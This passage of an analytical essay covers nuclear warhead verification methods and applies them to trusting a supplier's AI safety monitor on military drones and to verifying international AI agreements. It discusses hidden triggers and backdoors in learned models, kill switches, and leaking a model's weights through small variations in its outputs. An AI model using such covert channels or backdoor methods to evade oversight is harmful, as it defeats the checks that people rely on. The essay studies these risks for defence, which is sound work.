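A small total means the two objects are probably alike. One measurement takes two or three minutes, and the results were about as good as those of a modern detector system on the same laboratory sources.

Glaser and other colleagues later used data from a 4.5 kg plutonium ball to illustrate the method. They set the limit at 30, which a genuine object should exceed about once in 1,000 measurements. All 100 measurements of the ball stayed well below it. They also proposed storing the secret template on a punched card instead of a memory chip. The machine displays a fingerprint of the card, so the host can't replace the card later without the inspector noticing. The host can choose to reveal part of the template by laying a mask with holes over the card.

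The argument from age applies only to genuine old chips. A host could put a modern chip in an old-looking case, though an inspector could catch this by opening a few samples. The prototype also needs two new circuit cards, including one with a commercial high-voltage module, and both need checking like any other modern part. Still, authenticating a 6502 takes much less work than authenticating the processors in most of the earlier barriers.

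### Measurements that never record the secret

Information barriers collect secret data and then hide it, but there would be less to hide if the machine never collected the data. Padilla's *Disarmament Verification Via Intrinsically Safeguarded Information* describes a detector that keeps only a running total, adding one for each gamma ray in an expected energy range, subtracting one for each in an unwanted range, and ignoring the rest. In tests with barium and radium sources it was right only about 80% of the time, and an inspector would still have to trust the electronics that compute the total.

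Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston went further in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Philippe and his colleagues use marbles to explain how it works. Alice has two cups and wants to prove to Bob that they hold the same number of marbles, *X*, without telling him the number. She prepares two buckets, each with 100 − *X* marbles. Bob decides which cup to empty into which bucket and then counts the marbles in both buckets. If Alice is honest, he finds 100 in each, whatever *X* is.

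If the cups hold different numbers, Alice can prepare the buckets to make up the difference, but she has to guess which cup Bob will pour into which bucket. She has at most a 50% chance of avoiding detection in each round. After five rounds with fresh buckets, the probability that Bob has caught her is 1 − 1/2⁵, or about 97%.

A warhead inspection compares a trusted warhead with the object under inspection, using two sets of neutron detectors. A machine sends neutrons through each object, and the detectors behind it count how many get through at each point. Before the inspection, the host secretly loads each detector with the count needed to bring its expected total to an agreed number, such as 1,000. The inspector chooses which set of detectors to put behind which object. If the objects match, every detector should end up at about 1,000, so the counts don't form a picture of the warhead.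 The random variation in the counts also reveals nothing, provided the host loads the detectors with suitably random counts.

The proposed detectors are tubes of gel in which neutrons produce visible bubbles, so they contain no electronics to tamper with. The method also avoids the dispute over who handles the equipment last. Because the final counts contain no secrets, the inspector can examine the detectors after the measurement, which an ordinary information barrier doesn't allow.

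Early results came from computer simulations, and a Princeton team demonstrated the method in 2016 with blocks of ordinary metal in place of warheads. Princeton University (2016) lists several unsolved problems, including how to obtain and confirm the reference warhead. Two identical fakes would pass every round. The inspector could choose the reference from a deployed missile, where the host would be unlikely to keep a fake, but would then have to watch over it until the inspection.

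The host would also have to let someone fire neutrons at a real warhead, and would have to load the detectors without a mistake, since the wrong counts could reveal part of the design. GlobalSpec reports another objection, that the inspector can't examine the loaded detectors before the measurement. Randomly assigning the detector sets to objects gives some protection, since the host doesn't know which object each set will measure.

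### Use under a treaty

No treaty inspection seems to have used an information barrier to confirm a warhead. In 2019 Kütt and Glaser wrote that in almost thirty years of work, no system had satisfied both a host and an inspector at the same time. A year later Glaser and his colleagues wrote that nobody had yet authenticated one. Sandia was still working on the same problem in its designs from 2023 and 2024. In June 2022 Norway, Sweden, Britain and the United States tested inspector-supplied equipment at Y-12, an American nuclear weapons plant, but the disarmament agreement was imaginary and the four governments were on good terms.

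The measurement methods work. AVNG correctly identified kilogram quantities of plutonium, and Pantex has used template matching on real weapon parts for decades. But nobody has shown that an inspector who seriously suspects the host can authenticate such a machine and then trust its green light for a real warhead. Nor has anyone tested random selection of machines between real adversaries when one of them had a reason to alter the machines.

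This is partly because there is no treaty, so governments have had little reason to pay for a finished system. But the laboratories were already working on AVNG before the Trilateral Initiative ended in 2002 and did not finish it until 2009, even though it had a fixed purpose, willing engineers on both sides and only three yes-or-no results to produce.

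## Applying the remedies to military AI software

AVNG only had to measure plutonium, which doesn't change from year to year. The drone monitor has to work despite smoke, glare and unfamiliar scenery, and its programmers would probably revise it several times a year. The recipient can still ask for a specification, build its own version or insist on a joint audit, but all three protect it less fully than they would with a simple device.

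### The drone monitor under each remedy

The supplier could publish a specification that contains every check and threshold, and the recipient's programmers could follow it exactly. The recipient could instead take only the general idea and choose the checks, thresholds and tests itself. Or engineers from both states could write a single monitor together and examine each other's work. The table gives a rough judgement of the danger that would remain in each case.

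| Remedy | Kill switch | False assurance | Spying | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published specification, followed exactly | Low | Medium | Very low | Low |
| Recipient's own version | Very low | Low | Very low | Very low |
| Joint design and audit | Medium | Medium | Low | High |

A kill switch in a published specification would have to be written into the text, most likely as a number, such as a contrast threshold that the supplier's smoke generators can reach. False assurance is more likely, since a specification normally includes tests for the finished monitor and the supplier can leave the camouflage netting out of them. The recipient reveals nothing by reading the text, but if it copies the thresholds, the supplier knows how much smoke will stop its drones.

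A version written by the recipient does at least as well in every column of the table, but the recipient is exposed to its own programmers' mistakes, and the supplier never learns whether the monitor works. Some risk of false assurance remains because the recipient may borrow the supplier's list of dangerous conditions without noticing what it omits.

Joint design is the most cooperative remedy, but it works worst here. Foreign engineers would help write code that can stop the weapon, and they would know that code better than any outside inspector. They would also learn what data the drone's sensors produce and when its commanders want it to hold fire. In return, the supplier would at least know that a decent monitor existed.

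Joint designers have some protection against each other. In discussing security devices for AI chips, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) argues that if both sides have to justify every design choice in detail, a choice with an ulterior motive will be hard to defend. The supplier could also promise to fly the same monitor on its own drones, so that a weakness would endanger both states. This promise would discourage a crude flaw, but not one that can be triggered only with a secret key, as in Dual EC. And the supplier could quietly remove the monitor from its own drones before a war.

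### Which tools are easiest to trust

A test protocol is only text, such as instructions to film a vehicle from five distances in thick fog and count how often the model recognises it. The recipient can run the test with its own equipment and add any conditions that the supplier left out.

A test framework is software, but a military can keep it in the laboratory. Britain's AI Security Institute released Inspect, an open-source test framework, in 2024. Inspect feeds test questions to a model, collects the answers and passes them to a scoring program. The questions are separate from the framework, so a military could download Inspect, run it on an isolated computer and use only its own questions. It would have to write some new parts, because the institute built Inspect for language models rather than drone cameras.

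Frameworks like Inspect also depend on many open-source packages, and somebody could hide a backdoor in one of those. In 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking half a second too long. He traced the delay to a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression program that many versions of Linux include. A contributor had spent more than two years winning the trust of the program's maintainer before inserting it. On an isolated computer, a backdoor in Inspect could do little except falsify scores, and the recipient could recalculate some of those by hand.

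Bucknall and colleagues see limited risk in rivals writing test questions together. They see more risk in joint test exercises, where each side may need access to computers or models it could tamper with. They also think rivals could cooperate more safely on testing monitors than on testing the models that the monitors watch. For example, two militaries could publish films of civilian vehicles in smoke and compare how many false alarms their monitors raise.

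A conventional monitor, in which programmers wrote every rule, is harder to trust because it goes into the drone. But it doesn't take much code to compare a position with a map or confirm that an officer has approved a shot, and engineers can use mathematical proof to check a small program. In 2009, for example, Australian researchers completed a machine-checked proof that seL4, an operating system core with roughly 8,700 lines of code, meets its specification. Engineers in an American project later installed seL4 on an unmanned helicopter, and attackers who already controlled one part of its mission computer couldn't break into the rest.

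A monitor that is a learned model is the hardest to trust, because inspectors can't rule out a backdoor in its weights. The check for unfamiliar conditions is most likely to need such a model. The recipient could let the learned part warn the operator but allow only the written rules to block a shot. The monitor would then prevent fewer mistakes, especially when an enemy had jammed the operator's link.

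### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Agnew could describe a PAL in a few lines because a correct code is easy to define, but nobody can define an unfamiliar picture so briefly. If the definition is in a model's weights, a complete specification has to include either the weights or the training pictures and method. A recipient that followed that specification exactly would still be installing the supplier's model.

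A second difficulty is that a monitor has to be updated for new cameras, decoys and jammers, whereas a lock can stay in a warhead for many years. Russian and American engineers took at least seven years to finish AVNG. If jamming methods changed every month, even a three-month audit would leave the drones always flying with an old version of the monitor.

The comparison with PALs is also weaker if the recipient tunes the monitor on secret films. A PAL's owner can change the secret code without changing how the lock works, but once the recipient had tuned the monitor to its own cameras, it would no longer be the version the supplier's engineers had approved.

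### Software that comes with a proof

George Necula and Peter Lee of Carnegie Mellon University developed proof-carrying code in the 1990s, as a way to run a stranger's program safely inside an operating system. For the drone monitor, it would work like this:

1. The recipient writes a policy, which is a mathematical statement of what a monitor on its drones may do.
2. The supplier writes a monitor and a proof that the monitor obeys the policy, and sends both.
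3. The recipient's own checking program confirms that each step of the proof is valid and that the proof applies to this exact monitor.
4. If any step fails, the recipient rejects the monitor.

Finding a proof can take years, but checking one is mechanical, just as checking a finished sudoku is easier than solving one. The checker can therefore be small enough for the recipient to write its own. If the proof covers the instructions the processor runs instead of the source code, a corrupted compiler can't add anything that breaks the policy.

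One line of the policy might be

block(*x*) ⇒ outside(*x*) or unapproved(*x*) or contrast(*x*) < *c*

where *x* is everything the monitor receives, including the pictures, the drone's position, the orders and the time. The line means that the monitor may block a shot only if the target is outside the authorised area, nobody has approved the attack, or the picture's contrast is below *c*. A hidden trigger, such as a date or a pattern on a ship's hull, would make the monitor block a shot when none of these conditions held. A monitor with such a trigger can't have a valid proof. An inspector would have to find the trigger, whereas here the recipient only has to refuse any monitor that arrives without a proof.

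The supplier could also send a new proof with every update, and the recipient could check it in minutes as long as the policy hadn't changed. If the supplier proved the property for every possible value of *c*, the recipient could tune *c* after delivery and keep its value secret.

The proof covers only what is in the policy. If the recipient uses the supplier's value of *c*, the smoke generators will still stop the drone, and the proof will still be valid. An enemy could also feed the drone a false satellite position so that a legitimate target appeared to be outside the authorised area. The proof assumes that the processor works as its manual describes, and a hardware trojan could make that assumption false. A policy about blocking shots does not prevent spying, so the recipient would need to add a line limiting what the monitor can send and to whom. Even then, a spy might learn something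 from how long the monitor takes to respond.

The largest gap is in verifying learned models. An engineer can prove that the monitor blocks a shot whenever the model's "unfamiliarity score" is above 0.8, but not that the model gives high scores to the right pictures, because nobody has defined mathematically which pictures those are.

Machine-checked proofs used to take too much work for most software. The seL4 team spent roughly 20 person-years on its project. AI has greatly reduced that work. In September 2025 Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues published a test in which language models had to write programs from formal specifications, with proofs that the programs met them. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proving, and on 27% in Lean, which automates less. On an easier Dafny task, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. AI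 has become far better at machine-checked proofs since that test.

The recipient doesn't have to trust the AI that writes a proof, even one made by its rival, because the checker will reject a bad proof. But no checker can detect what the recipient's policy has left out. An AI could help look for omissions, but the recipient would want one it trusted. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, suggest using AI to develop verification software and using at least as much computing power to have other AIs scrutinise it.

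### Proposals for verifying AI agreements

Researchers have also studied how rivals could check that each is keeping an agreement about AI, such as a limit on the size of new models. Most of their proposals are for data centres, where the inspected state owns the computers and its rival wants evidence of how it uses them. Each state has to decide whether to trust equipment that its rival may have tampered with.

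*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of evidence. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, devices that tap the cables between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The others are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. According to the paper, the human layers could probably start with little preparation, but states could probably get around the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress. It lists untrusted suppliers among the severe problems with on-chip security features.

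These layers are for operations that use thousands of chips for months, so most of them don't suit a drone with a few chips. The human layers still apply, because a programmer who knew about a backdoor in the monitor could reveal it no matter what hardware the monitor ran on.

Another proposal is a neutral data centre that both states guard. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes how it would work. The inspected state's computers would first produce a digital fingerprint of each job they ran, without revealing the data. The state would later bring the original data to the neutral centre, where computers would confirm that the data matched the fingerprint, check whether the job had followed the rules, and release only the result. The idea comes from a longer report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025).

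Both states would have to trust the neutral centre's computers, and Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order" in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). They expect most verification methods to need years of research, although states could often use physical inspections instead. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have demonstrated part of the idea by showing that organisations could inspect a program together and then run it on private data from several of them. The same method could be used to test a recipient's secret model on a supplier's secret pictures. But Harack warns that the makers of commercial secure chips didn't design them to withstand attacks by the United States or China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) makes a similar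 judgement about current AI chips.

A stricter approach assumes that neither side will ever trust the other's chips. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya treats every chip that a state didn't make and assemble itself as untrusted, even after inspection. He treats foreign software the same way unless someone can formally verify it. This is severe but reasonable, since a thorough laboratory examination takes days to weeks per device, according to *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026). *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no single technique gives enough protection against tampering during manufacture.

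*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway design based on this principle. The gateway records fingerprints of all the data entering and leaving a data centre. Passive glass splitters copy the light in the optical fibres, so each state can see what the other's equipment sends. Both states contribute to any random numbers the gateway needs, so neither can use them to hide a message.

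The inspected state could still hide information in the tiny variations between an AI model's answers. The designers calculate that, in the worst case, 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens (pieces of text) a second could leak 0.1 bits per token. That adds up to 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a large model in under three days. They think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months, but nobody has yet tested one against skilled attackers. Both designs also need guards around the building, and a drone over a battlefield can't be guarded that way.

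Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, most closely resemble the drone monitor. Petrie and colleagues would put each AI chip in a sealed case with a second processor that can monitor everything going in and out. This processor could confirm how the owner uses the chip, or block forbidden work. If anyone opened the case, the device would erase its secret keys. Anyone could read the design, but both states would have to trust that the factory had followed it and that the case could withstand tampering by a government's best engineers.

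A flexHEG might also block its chip if the owner missed a regular update, for instance one due every three months. If a rival had to approve the updates, it could block the chip by withholding approval. The plan lets states decide who controls the updates. The owner could keep control, but the rival would then have less assurance.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that if rivals can't agree on one design, each bloc could make its own processor, and the device could lock down whenever the two gave different outputs. This would keep either side from forging a result in a data centre, but on a drone it would give each side a kill switch, because either processor could cause a lockdown by giving a different output. The drone could instead hold fire only when both states' monitors detected a mistake. That would remove the kill switch, but the supplier's monitor would then prevent only mistakes that the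 recipient's monitor also caught.

Aarne and Petrie consider putting flexHEGs in drones to prove, for example, that a person must approve each attack, but they call the idea quite speculative. They don't know how to stop the owner from replacing the device with an unrestricted chip when a war starts, or how a rival could check the installation without learning too much about the drone.

Estimates of when flexHEGs could be ready vary. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is more cautious. It rates 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that those most useful for treaties are the least mature. For on-chip metering, which includes flexHEGs, it cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide use. The estimates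 are partly compatible, because a first working version is much easier than wide use.

Some proposals openly include a kill switch. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes security circuits throughout a chip that keep it from working without a valid licence. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and finds kill switches in four, but leaves sovereignty aside. Concerns about sovereignty would probably decide whether a military accepted a kill switch, since Chinese regulators objected to the H20 over one that nobody had shown to exist.

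### Objections and replies

Publishing a specification or source code helps attackers as well as honest users. An enemy that knew the monitor checked contrast would know to try smoke. Cryptographers usually reply that a good system stays secure even if everything about it except the key is public. This is true of the part of the monitor that checks an officer's approval code, but it applies less well to the contrast check, because an enemy could estimate its secret threshold fairly closely by watching which attacks the drones abandoned.

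Published tests have a similar weakness, since a developer can train a model to pass the exact questions without making it safer. Harack therefore thinks the tester may need to keep some of its questions secret. The supplier could publish the framework and the general method, and each military could write its own questions.

Bucknall and colleagues suggest open development and rewards for finding flaws as a defence against backdoors, and the XZ case partly supports this. The backdoor got past the project's maintainer, but an outsider found it about five weeks after the first infected release, before most users had installed it. But he found it partly by luck, and a supplier would put more work into a backdoor for a rival's weapons. A hostile intelligence service could also pay a finder more to keep quiet than the project could pay for a report. Rewards would therefore work best alongside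 the recipient's own inspection.

The recipient may also do nothing with the published material. The supplier would then have given away some knowledge and gained no safety. Supporters can reply that the supplier loses little by publishing and that the recipient has its own reasons to want drones that don't attack the wrong targets. This is a decent argument for trying, but when planning for a crisis, the supplier still couldn't assume that the recipient had installed the monitor in its drones. Confirming this would require inspections or something like a flexHEG, which would bring back the foreign access that the recipient wanted to avoid.

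Secrecy rules are the most serious obstacle to a joint audit. American arms export rules generally bar engineers from helping China with weapons, even by giving advice. Bucknall and colleagues note that academics may also have to check whether foreign partners are on sanctions lists and whether their own research involves controlled technologies. China has its own secrecy laws and would be unlikely to let Americans read a drone's targeting code. Governments can make exceptions, as the United States and Russia did for AVNG, but that machine was never part of a weapon.

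The two states could avoid part of this problem by auditing only the proof checker, which contains nothing about drones. American and Chinese engineers could each write a checker and run both on thousands of public proofs. A disagreement would point to a mistake in at least one of the checkers. Each military could then use its own checker at home, with a policy it never showed to anyone.
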